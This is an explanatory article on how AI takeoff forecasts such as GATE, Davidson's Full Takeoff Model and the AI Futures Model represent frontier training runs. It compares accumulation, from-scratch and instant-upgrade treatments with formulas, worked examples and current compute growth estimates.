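# One continuous training run or many separate ones: how AI takeoff forecasts model frontier training

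## What a training run is and why forecasts have to represent it

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from the supply of computer chips and the rate at which algorithms improve, which analysts can measure and extrapolate. Training is the computation that uses these chips and algorithms to produce a model people can use, so every forecast also has to assume something about how training proceeds. Some forecasters treat it as a single run that never ends, so that each month's computation adds to everything before it. Others assume that developers train each new model from scratch, and still others that a better algorithm immediately improves the existing model. These assumptions can give quite different dates for the same level of AI, even with the same chips and algorithms.

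### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Like most modern AI, it is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. To train the network, software gives it a piece of data, measures how wrong its prediction was, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is a period of this computation that ends in a usable model.

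The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain the network on a huge and varied body of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model's weights. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a correct proof or a working program. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software and releases it to customers or only to its own staff. Internal release matters for forecasts of AI research because the developer's own researchers may be the first to benefit.

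Most developers keep their training timetables private, but the Allen Institute for AI published a full one for Olmo 3, a family of models much smaller than those at the commercial frontier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the larger version took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, including two short follow-on stages, and that post-training took about nine days. During training, the team saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. A developer can test a checkpoint, go back to it after a crash, or release it while training continues. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Whether those 21 days count as a new run or as part of the old one is partly a matter of convention.

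Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other methods as mostly harnessing what pretraining produced. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), points out that the usual measure of pretraining, the model's error in predicting text, does not depend on reinforcement learning, although that stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Some evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on a combined capability index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If the frontier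 is similar, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a forecast that equates training with pretraining leaves out a large part of progress.

### FLOP, software efficiency and effective compute

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, can perform about 10^15 of them per second at peak speed. In the Olmo 3 run, each chip processed about 1,960 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so 5.5 trillion tokens took 2.8 billion chip-seconds. The chips ran at about 41% of their peak speed, so the whole run took a little over 10^24 FLOP.

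A raw count of FLOP doesn't account for better algorithms or data, which let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computation. Software efficiency is a multiplier that measures how much one physical FLOP is worth relative to a base year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software being worth ten with 2020 software. On those numbers, a 2025 run of 10^24 physical FLOP has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, which is how much computation a developer using 2020 software would need to match it.

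Gains of this size do occur. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. The average rate of improvement is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. "Software" here includes training data as well as model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times.

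Many forecasts use the effective compute of the largest training run as a stand-in for capability, mainly because research on scaling laws has found that a model's performance follows fairly simple functions of the compute used to train it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well as software-adjusted compute. Effective compute is also practical because it combines money, chips and research into one number, so the forecaster needs only one further assumption, about what a given amount of it can do. In Davidson's central case, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP (in 2020 terms) and all of them at 10^36.

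The single multiplier is a simplification, because some improvements are worth more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: one change to a network's design might save about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three quarters of it at 10^25. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found larger gains in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind most current models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Those runs were tiny, and the paper's estimates for frontier scale are extrapolated far beyond them. Still, a forecaster who applies one efficiency figure to runs of every size will get some of them wrong, whether the forecast assumes one continuous training run or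 many separate ones.

### Why takeoff forecasts depend on training

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large economic or research impact to matching or far exceeding people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of its start and end differ. In Davidson's 2023 framework, takeoff starts when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could do the same for every such task. The median estimate of its length is about three years.

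A feedback loop could make takeoff fast. As Davidson (2026) describes it in *Updates from METR report*, more capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. In an earlier version of the post, Davidson judged that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of research. If the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without additional chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

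The last step of the loop involves a delay. A better training algorithm begins as a research result, perhaps some code and a few small experiments, and speeds up the next round of work only once it is part of a model that researchers can use. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. That hardly matters in a forecast that spans decades, but it matters a lot in a takeoff that might last a year, because any gain that needs a full retraining can go round the loop only about four times. Other gains avoid this delay, and Forethought's examples include better prompting, better use of tools, and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run.

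### Three treatments of the same discovery

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed set of chips that deliver one unit of physical compute a day. It has just finished a 90-day training run, so its best model was trained with 90 units of effective compute. The same day, its researchers find an algorithm that is twice as efficient, and they make no further discoveries.

In an accumulation model, training is one run that never ends. The 90 units already accumulated still count as 90, and each new day adds two units instead of one. The next day the total is 92, and the laboratory's AI is barely better than before. After three months the total is 90 + 180 = 270.

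In a from-scratch model, the laboratory starts a new run at zero. After a day, that run has only two units and is useless, so everyone keeps working with the 90-unit model. Three months later the new run ends, and a 180-unit model replaces the old one. The timing of the discovery also matters, because each run keeps the algorithms it began with. If the researchers had found the algorithm on day 30 of a 90-day run, they would have waited 60 days for the next run to begin and 90 more for it to finish.

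In an instant-upgrade model, software efficiency multiplies all training compute, including compute the laboratory spent before the discovery. The next day the model is worth 180 units. Three months later it is still worth 180, because the chips, and therefore the size of a 90-day run, have not changed. (A version that also kept adding each day's new computation would reach 360.)

| Treatment | Effective compute of the best usable model, next day | Three months later |
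|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 92 | 270 |
| From-scratch | 90 | 180 |
| Instant-upgrade | 180 | 180 |

Which of the three models is ahead changes over time. The instant-upgrade model is far ahead on the first day, but after three months the from-scratch model has caught up with it and the accumulation model has overtaken both. The accumulation model's lead comes entirely from carry-over, the part of the old training that still counts towards the new AI model. Whether developers can keep that part is an engineering question, and how much carry-over matters depends on how fast the supply of chips is growing.

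The gaps are easier to judge when converted to time. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year, the gap between 180 and 270 units equals about two months of progress, and the gap between 90 and 180 equals about three and a half. At slower rates, the same gaps represent more time.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Continuous training and continuous takeoff are separate ideas, and either can hold without the other. Continuous training is an assumption about how computation adds up inside a developer's data centres, while continuous takeoff is the claim that AI's abilities rise without sudden jumps.

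Separate runs can produce a fairly smooth trend if developers finish them often enough. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the prediction error of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. They fitted a line with a single bend, a change of pace rather than a jump, in February 2026, after which the error fell about seven times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier bend, in April 2024, after which the best scores on its capability index grew almost twice as fast. But separate runs can also delay progress and then deliver it all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) explains the 2026 bend roughly this way: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the first model to succeed brought two years of research into use together.

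The choice of test can also make a single uninterrupted run appear to jump in ability. Ettinger and colleagues note that many tasks appear "emergent", meaning that small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. A finer measure, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, can improve steadily over the same range of model sizes.

Accumulation can also be confused with learning from use, in which a system updates its weights as it works. Researchers often call this online or continual learning. An accumulation model does not require it, because the copies that customers use can stay unchanged after release while the developer keeps training in its own data centre and releases a new checkpoint every few months. Learning from use is also compatible with separate runs, since a developer could discard the weights of a model that learned from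 its users every day and train the successor from scratch. The three treatments differ over how much a new algorithm and the old training contribute to the developer's next model, and how soon.

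## How the main forecasting models represent training

The effective compute of a run is easy to calculate when the run uses the same algorithms throughout. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate it when algorithms improve during a run or between runs. The accumulation, from-scratch and instant-upgrade models handle these cases differently.

### The three treatments as formulas

The formulas share four symbols:

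- Q(t) is the physical compute that a developer spends on training per day at date t, in FLOP.
- S(t) is software efficiency at date t.
- C(t) is the effective compute of the best usable model at date t.
- u stands for each date in turn when a formula adds up a period of training.

In an accumulation model, each day's training joins the total at that day's efficiency:

dC/dt = S(t) × Q(t)

The left-hand side is the rate at which effective compute grows. Adding up this growth from a starting date 0 gives the total:

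C(t) = C(0) + ∫ S(u) Q(u) du, for u from 0 to t

No term in the equation is negative, so the total never falls.

A from-scratch model needs two more symbols: a, the date on which a run starts, and L, its length in days. When the run ends, the new model has an effective compute of

C(a + L) = S(a) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from a to a + L

Q is inside the integral because the developer may add chips during the run, while S(a) is outside it because the algorithms are fixed on the first day. C(t) stays at its value from the previous run until the current run ends. If each run starts as soon as the last one ends, the best usable model just before a run ends uses algorithms that are two run lengths old.

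An instant-upgrade model multiplies the physical compute of a run, F(t), by today's efficiency:

C(t) = S(t) × F(t)

F(t) is the size of training run that the developer's current chips or budget allow, for example L days of computation at the current rate. The formula can mean either that a better algorithm improves the existing weights without more training or that the developer retrains the whole model instantly, and both readings give the same numbers.

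The formulas differ in which day's algorithms they use to value each FLOP. For a FLOP performed on day 40 of a 90-day run, the accumulation formula uses the algorithms of day 40. The from-scratch formula uses those of day 0, and the instant-upgrade formula, once the run is over, uses those of day 90. Suppose the chips deliver one unit of compute a day, and software efficiency grows exponentially from 1 to 2 over the 90 days. The 90 units of physical compute are then worth 90 effective units in the from-scratch model, about 130 in the accumulation model and 180 in the instant-upgrade model. The accumulation model also adds its 130 units to the effective compute from all the developer's earlier training.

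At the end of a run, the instant-upgrade figure is S(a + L)/S(a) times the from-scratch figure. This ratio is how much the algorithms improved during the run. It is close to 1 when research is slow and can become very large when it is fast.

The from-scratch formula is also the most awkward to simulate. With the other two, a program can calculate the next step from the current values alone, but simulating separate runs also requires storing how good the algorithms were when the current run began, and the forecaster has to decide when runs start and how long they last. This may be partly why none of the four forecasting models described below uses separate runs in its main version.

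### GATE

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, is the clearest example of accumulation. It simulates a whole economy in which one imaginary planner decides how much to spend on chips, research and other goods, with the aim of making people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. The planner also divides computing power between training and inference, which means running finished models to do work. Equation 1 of the paper then gives the size of the largest training run, C_T:

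dC_T/dt = D(t)

D(t) is the effective compute that the planner devotes to training at time t, or S(t) × Q(t) in the notation above. The paper calls this continuous training, with compute "incrementally added to the largest training run at each timestep". Because a single planner controls all training, the equation also pools the world's training compute into one run, whereas real developers train separately and do not merge their models.

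C_T determines which tasks AI can do. *GATE* first adjusts it for inference compute, because a model can do better with more computation to work on a problem. In the paper's example, a model with 10^30 FLOP of training and up to 100 times the usual inference compute performs like one with 10^31 FLOP of training. The share of tasks that AI can automate then rises linearly with the logarithm of the adjusted figure until it reaches 100%. Users can set how many orders of magnitude this rise spans. If it spans four, Davidson's best guess for a similar gap, each doubling of C_T automates another 7.5% of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. In an instant-upgrade model, a discovery that doubled software efficiency would automate that 7.5% on the same day. Under equation 1, the discovery would not change which tasks AI can do that day, but would only make the set of tasks expand faster.

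The treatment of chips is quite different. Equation 12 in *GATE* tracks the effective computing power of all the chips in the economy, called C_chips here to keep it apart from the training total:

dC_chips/dt = C_chips × (dS/dt)/S − δ × C_chips + I × H × S

The first term is the effect of better software on existing chips. If software efficiency rises by 10%, so does their value. The second is the loss of old chips, at a yearly rate δ. The third is the contribution of new chips, where I is investment and H is the computing power that a dollar buys. The paper points out that better software improves every chip in the economy, while better hardware improves only the chips that people buy from then on.

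A second asymmetry follows from setting the two equations side by side. Equation 1 has no counterpart to the software term in equation 12. If it had one, it would read

dC_T/dt = D(t) + C_T × (dS/dt)/S

and each discovery would raise the value of past training as well as future training. Without that term, completed training resembles old hardware, since it keeps the efficiency of its own date. (Unlike old hardware, it never wears out or becomes obsolete.)

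For example, suppose the economy's chips supply 100 units of effective compute a year, half of which goes to training, and the training total so far is 60 units. A discovery then doubles software efficiency overnight. Training now receives 100 units a year instead of 50, but the total is still 60. After a year, the total is 160 units. It would have been 110 without the discovery, and 220 if the discovery had also doubled the value of past training.

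It makes physical sense to treat chips and training differently, because a chip can switch to a new algorithm almost immediately, whereas a set of weights is the product of the algorithm that trained it. Better software can also help with inference right away by letting the same chips run more copies of a finished model, which the software term in equation 12 captures.

The paper gives two reasons for modelling training as continuous. One is that training budgets grow exponentially, so the most recent increments make up most of the total and it hardly matters whether compute arrives smoothly or in separate runs. This argument works only while growth continues, and *GATE* itself includes several things that can slow it: the cost of new chips rises steeply when the economy tries to expand the supply quickly, software efficiency approaches a ceiling, and waste heat limits usable compute to 2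 × 10^38 FLOP a year. If a simulation runs into one of these limits before AI can do every task, equation 1 still counts all the old training, even though the latest increments are no longer much larger than it.

The other reason is that developers already train iteratively. The paper lists pretraining, training on synthetic data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, specialised training for particular tasks and continual updates, and notes that developers can deploy early checkpoints while training continues. These practices are good evidence that a single model can keep improving after its first release. A total that never restarts also requires the model's successor to start from the old weights, but the practices are weaker evidence for that because the successor may have a different design.

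Under Equation 1, the planner also never has to choose between starting a large run now and waiting for a better algorithm, because past training still counts toward the total after algorithms improve. Waiting can still be worthwhile, since later FLOP count for more, but the planner can postpone any share of the training. Real developers do face this choice when they train from scratch, because they commit a whole run to one set of algorithms.

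### The Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model is the simulation behind Davidson's 2023 estimates of takeoff speed. Epoch AI, which later built GATE, also wrote the code for the Full Takeoff Model, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. GATE's link between compute and automation draws on Davidson's work, but the two models treat training in opposite ways.

Davidson calculates the largest training run as a product of three numbers:

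effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

At each timestep, the program multiplies the current values together and uses the result to work out how many tasks AI can automate. It then calculates how much software, hardware and spending improve during that timestep, given the people, AI systems and money devoted to them. The program uses the improved values in the next timestep's multiplication. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical companion to the report, outlines the same cycle. Economic and research output in one period determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next, and the biggest training run links effective compute to automation.

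Some quantities in the model accumulate, including the stock of AI chips and total past research, but the product for the largest run has no term for earlier training. In effect, the world trains a new model with the latest algorithms at every timestep and finishes it immediately. The product also has no term for the length of the run, because spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the same total whether the chips take one month or six. However, how much computation a dollar buys depends in part on how much of a chip's life the run uses.

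Because the three numbers multiply, their growth rates add up. In a simplified calculation without any AI automation, Davidson estimated that the largest run would grow about fivefold a year while developers could still claim a larger share of the world's chips, and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Software contributed only about 31% a year. Under the formula alone, halving the training budget would halve the effective compute of the largest run, so the best AI would get worse. A simulation that allowed for spending cuts would need an extra rule to keep the best model so far. In a model that adds up training over time, the total would keep rising after a cut, but more slowly.

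Leaving out retraining time was a small simplification under the assumptions used in 2023. Davidson chose a deliberately cautious estimate, that the algorithms relevant to general AI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years. At that pace, algorithms improve by about 7% during a 90-day run, so the instant-upgrade and from-scratch formulas give almost the same result. At Epoch AI's more recent best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, algorithms improve by about 76% over the same run.

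Even with the 2023 parameters, the simplification matters most near the end of takeoff, when the gap becomes large. In the model's median results, five years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, software takes 2.4 years to double. One year before, it takes 0.2 years. At that rate, the algorithms at the end of a 90-day run are more than twice as efficient as those at the start.

Davidson listed the missing delays among the model's limitations and mentioned repeated multi-month training runs as a possible bottleneck once AI reaches human level. He adjusted the final forecast by hand, making takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for slow adoption of AI in research, slow reassignment of workers and tasks such as gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump.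 The published forecast therefore depends less on instant retraining than the simulation's raw output does.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It forecasts how AI will come to automate AI research, starting with coding and continuing to superintelligence. Its equation for effective compute, E, is another product:

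E(t) = C_train(t) × S(t)

Here C_train is the physical compute for training, a fixed share of the developer's total. The rest goes to experiments and to running AI coders. The model measures E relative to today's training process.

Software efficiency grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R(t)

where R is research effort and β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Research effort is the product of two things: how many useful experiments the developer can carry out, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them. A rise in E lets AI automate more coding, which speeds up experiments, and it also improves AI's research taste. Both raise R, which makes S grow faster, and S feeds straight back into E.

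This is the instant-upgrade form, in which any gain in S raises E at once. The equation has no term for an earlier run and no waiting time for a new one. It would make little difference whether C_train stood for a number of chips or for the total computation of a run of fixed length, since these differ only by a constant factor. The treatment of software matters more here than in Davidson's simplified calculation, where extra spending and better chips accounted for most of the progress, because most progress towards human-level AI comes from software in most of the AI Futures Model's simulations.

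The way the forecasters fitted the model to data partly makes up for the missing delay. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the original version of the model used these measurements to set the effective compute required for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

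METR's measurements come from finished models, so they already reflect the usual wait between the discovery of an algorithm and its use in a model. As long as software improves at a steady rate, a fixed wait divides effective compute by a constant, which a curve fitted to the measurements already accounts for. If software improves tenfold a year and the wait is 90 days, the constant is about 1.8. If research accelerates and software improves a hundredfold a year, the divisor rises to about 3.1, and a curve fitted to the slower period no longer corrects for it. This should matter little for forecasts of the next year or so, but more for forecasts of what happens after AI has automated research.

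When a user asked why the model didn't divide compute optimally between training and experiments, one of the developers sketched an alternative with a single frontier run each year. Its training budget would include only the chips in the main training system, and only for the part of the year they spent on the run. The difficulty was that the relevant software efficiency is probably the efficiency at the start of the run (S(a) in the from-scratch formula), which an earlier step of the simulation has already determined. The same developer noted that a company trying to maximize its effective compute by a fixed deadline would use all its chips for experiments first and later switch them all to training, which a model with fixed shares cannot represent.

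### Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, study a narrower period. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the supply of chips stays constant and only software improves. With constant factors left out, their equations are:

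- dS/dt ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β), the growth of software
- R = L^α × X^(1−α), the research input
- L ∝ S, the labour of AI researchers

X is the fixed amount of compute available for experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 if adding parallel research effort brings diminishing returns, α is the weight of labour relative to experiments, and β again describes how much harder improvements become.

In the last equation, where a training run would belong, AI labour instead rises in step with software, so if software is twice as good this week, the company has twice as much research labour this week. With the number of chips fixed, this is equivalent to the instant-upgrade formula. It also means that each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up whenever λα is larger than β.

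The pace in this scenario leaves very little time for retraining. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. In their median case, they also assume that full automation makes it improve about eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. During a three-month training run, which Forethought considers typical of a leading model, software would double about eight times and become roughly 250 times as good. A model trained from scratch over those three months would include only the improvements that researchers had found by the first day.

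That comparison exaggerates the problem, because "software" is defined broadly. It doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when it makes an equally useful improvement of another kind. Better prompting and more efficient inference both count without a new training run, but gains in training efficiency require one. To put these gains in the same units, Davidson and Houlden imagine a developer using a twofold gain to train a new model with twice the effective compute. They estimate that this is worth two doublings of software, as much as having four times as many copies. Their estimate of how much software progress speeds up further progress therefore includes the benefits of retraining, but their main simulation leaves out the time retraining takes.

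They also tested a variant in which developers retrain each model from scratch and use some of the software progress to shorten the runs. Their broad conclusion was still that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change.

### Comparison of the models

The table classifies each model by its equation for training or, where it has none, by how quickly better software leads to better AI.

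| Model | Treatment | What happens to old training |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* (2025) | Accumulation | It stays in the total for good, at the efficiency of the date when it took place |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson, 2023) | Instant-upgrade | It has no role; each timestep recalculates the largest run from current software, hardware and spending |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Instant-upgrade | It has no separate term; current software efficiency multiplies current training compute |
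| Davidson and Houlden (2025), main version | Instant-upgrade, with a fixed supply of chips | The equations contain no training runs; AI labour rises in step with software |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025), retraining variant | From-scratch, with runs that become shorter | Developers start again with each new model |

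## How much old training adds when compute grows quickly, slowly or not at all

An accumulation model's lead over a from-scratch model depends on how fast training compute is growing. If a developer's compute grows fivefold every year, most of its training is recent, so older work adds fairly little. If the amount of training stays the same from year to year, the older work eventually adds up to many times any single run.

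### The carry-over ratio

The gap is easiest to calculate if algorithms stay the same, so that a FLOP always has the same value. Suppose Q, the physical compute a developer uses for training each year, grows exponentially at a rate g. Fivefold growth a year means e^g = 5, so g is about 1.61.

Adding up all training until date T gives

accumulated training = ∫ Q(u) du, for u from −∞ to T = Q(T) / g

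A run that takes L years and ends at T contains

single run = ∫ Q(u) du, for u from T − L to T = Q(T) × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g

Dividing the accumulated training by the single run gives the carry-over ratio:

carry-over ratio = 1 / (1 − e^(−gL))

The term e^(−gL) is the share of the accumulated total that predates the run. If compute grows fivefold a year and the run lasts one year, that share is a fifth, so the total is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times the run. If the run lasts three months, the share is about two thirds, and the total is 3.0 times the run.

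| Growth in training compute per year | Three-month run | Six-month run | One-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 10.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| None | 4 for each year of past training | 2 for each year | 1 for each year |

If compute doesn't grow, the ratio of total training compute to one run's compute equals the number of runs that would fit into the developer's history, so it rises without limit. After ten years of constant training, the total is 40 times the compute of a three-month run.

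These figures apply on the day a run ends. If the developer then starts another run, the accumulated total keeps growing while the best usable model stays the same. With fivefold growth and three-month runs, the ratio climbs from 3.0 to 4.5 during the next run, then returns to 3.0 when that run ends.

### Steady growth turns the gap into a delay

When growth is steady, the carry-over ratio doesn't depend on the date T, so an accumulation model is ahead of a from-scratch model by the same factor every year. The two forecasts are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. At fivefold growth, training compute takes about eight months to grow by a factor of 3.0, so the from-scratch forecast lags the accumulation forecast by about that long. For one-year runs the lag is less than two months, again counting from the day a run ends.

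A forecaster can remove this difference by calibrating the models. Suppose today's best model came from a three-month run of 10^27 FLOP, and the forecaster thinks AI needs a thousand times as much training to automate all cognitive tasks. The threshold is then 10^30 FLOP in a from-scratch model and 3 × 10^30 in an accumulation model, where today's total is 3 × 10^27. Both models reach their thresholds in about 4.3 years.

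Adding up old training works only if the forecaster measures the threshold the same way. Davidson's central estimate of 10^36 effective FLOP for full automation is for a single run, so comparing it with an accumulated total, without raising the threshold to match, would give too early a date.

### A fixed yearly budget narrows the gap

The ratios so far are for a developer that always gives training the same share of its chips, so a three-month run gets only three months of that share. A developer could instead set a training budget for the whole year and use it all in one three-month run, leaving more chips for experiments and customers during the other nine months. The run would then contain a full year of training compute, and the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.25 at fivefold growth and from 10.4 to 3.0 at 1.5-fold growth, as shown in the last column of the table.

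A developer can fit a year's usual training compute into the last three months only if it can move enough chips to training. At fivefold annual growth, those months supply about 41% of the year's compute, so training would need 2.4 times its usual share of the chips. A developer that normally gives training 30% of its chips would have to give it 72% during the run. With a constant supply of chips, training would need four times its usual share, which is impossible for a developer that normally uses more than a quarter of its chips for training.

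The developer would also finish only one frontier run a year. Just before the next run ended, its best model would be almost a year old, and the ratio would have climbed from 1.25 to 6.25. The average delay over the cycle, compared with an accumulation model, falls only from about ten months to about eight.

### Barnett's argument about recycled models

Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, derives the one-year version of the same formula by considering how much a developer gains from using an old model to help train a new one. In the simplest version, the developer completes one run a year, and each is r times as large as the one before. After many years, the latest run makes up (r − 1)/r of all the compute used so far. Even perfect recycling would therefore give the developer the equivalent of at most r/(r − 1) times the latest run's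 compute. This factor is the carry-over ratio for L = 1.

Barnett applied this to growth rates that Epoch AI had estimated in 2022:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Greatest possible gain from recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 4.2-fold | 1.3 times |
| Physical training compute and software | 10.5-fold | 1.1 times |
| Hardware efficiency only, with constant spending | 1.3-fold | 4.1 times |
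| Hardware efficiency and software, with constant spending | 3.3-fold | 1.4 times |

(For growth of exactly 1.3-fold the formula gives 4.3, so the 4.1 presumably comes from a growth rate before rounding.)

The report then considers two ways to recycle a model. In "kickstarting", the new model learns from the old one's outputs, especially early in training. Barnett's equation is

A_n = C_n + α × A_(n−1)

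Here C_n is the compute of run n, A_n is the compute a developer would need to match the result from scratch, r is the factor by which compute grows from one run to the next, and α is the fraction of the old training's value that survives, between 0 and 1. After many runs, A/C settles at r/(r − α). With one run a year, 4.8-fold annual growth in compute and 90% of the old value surviving, old training adds the equivalent of about 23% more compute to each run. The original kickstarting experiments showed larger savings, with new models reaching a baseline in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps. But reaching the old model's level quickly saves little when the new run is several times larger than the old one.

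The other method, "model augmentation", keeps the old weights, changes the design or training method, and trains further. The danger is that the old design prevents the model from benefiting fully from newer algorithms. Barnett represents this with

A_n = β × P_n × C_n + A_(n−1)

where P_n is algorithmic efficiency and β is the fraction of new algorithmic progress that the recycled model can use. If P × C grows G-fold a year, A settles at βG/(G − 1) times the effective compute of a run from scratch. Augmentation therefore pays in the long run only if β is above (G − 1)/G. At Barnett's 10.5-fold growth, that is about 0.90, so a developer that missed more than a tenth of the new progress would do better to start again.

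Barnett concluded that neither method would make large training runs much more efficient. Kickstarting seemed more likely to catch on because it lets researchers change the design while reusing what the old model learned. Barnett therefore expected recycling to have little effect on competition or safety, since a company without the previous best model wouldn't be at much of a disadvantage and early models would have little influence on the properties of later ones. The report leaves open whether this would still hold if AI contributed to algorithmic research, because even a modest improvement from recycling might then speed up that research.

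*GATE* cites this work as "Barnett, 2023" when it argues that the most recent training dominates the total, and Barnett was one of *GATE*'s core contributors. The citation supports the argument for one-year runs and fast growth. *GATE* also calculates in yearly steps by default, so the one-year ratio is a natural comparison. For three-month runs at fivefold growth, however, the ratio is 3.0, which is not negligible, though it is harmless after calibration. In the third row of Barnett's table, where spending stops growing, the gain is 4.1 times.

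### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis recommended annual growth of four- to fivefold as a baseline for forecasts. Our World in Data gives growth of 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for a wider set of notable models. Its highest estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

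These figures describe the size of whole runs, while g in the carry-over ratio is the growth in compute spent per day. If runs are getting longer, compute per run grows faster than compute per day. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing fivefold growth by 1.4 gives about 3.6-fold growth in daily compute, which raises the ratio for a three-month run from 3.0 to 3.7.

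The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

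Leading developers' compute can keep growing faster than the world's supply only if they take a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 3.3-fold, they would go from a quarter to all of it in a little over three years. Their spending is growing somewhat more slowly than that, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

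The 1.5-fold row in the first table corresponds roughly to constant yearly spending on chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget would buy about 1.5 times as much new computing power each year as it did the year before.

Estimates of software progress vary much more:

- The best guess from Epoch AI mentioned earlier is tenfold a year.
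- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is 2.8-fold progress a year, but their 90% interval, from 2 to 22 months, covers everything from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.
- In the small experiments by Patel and Han, multiplying the gains from data and model design gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Frontier developers, with private methods and runs far larger than the 10^19 FLOP tested, may have done better.

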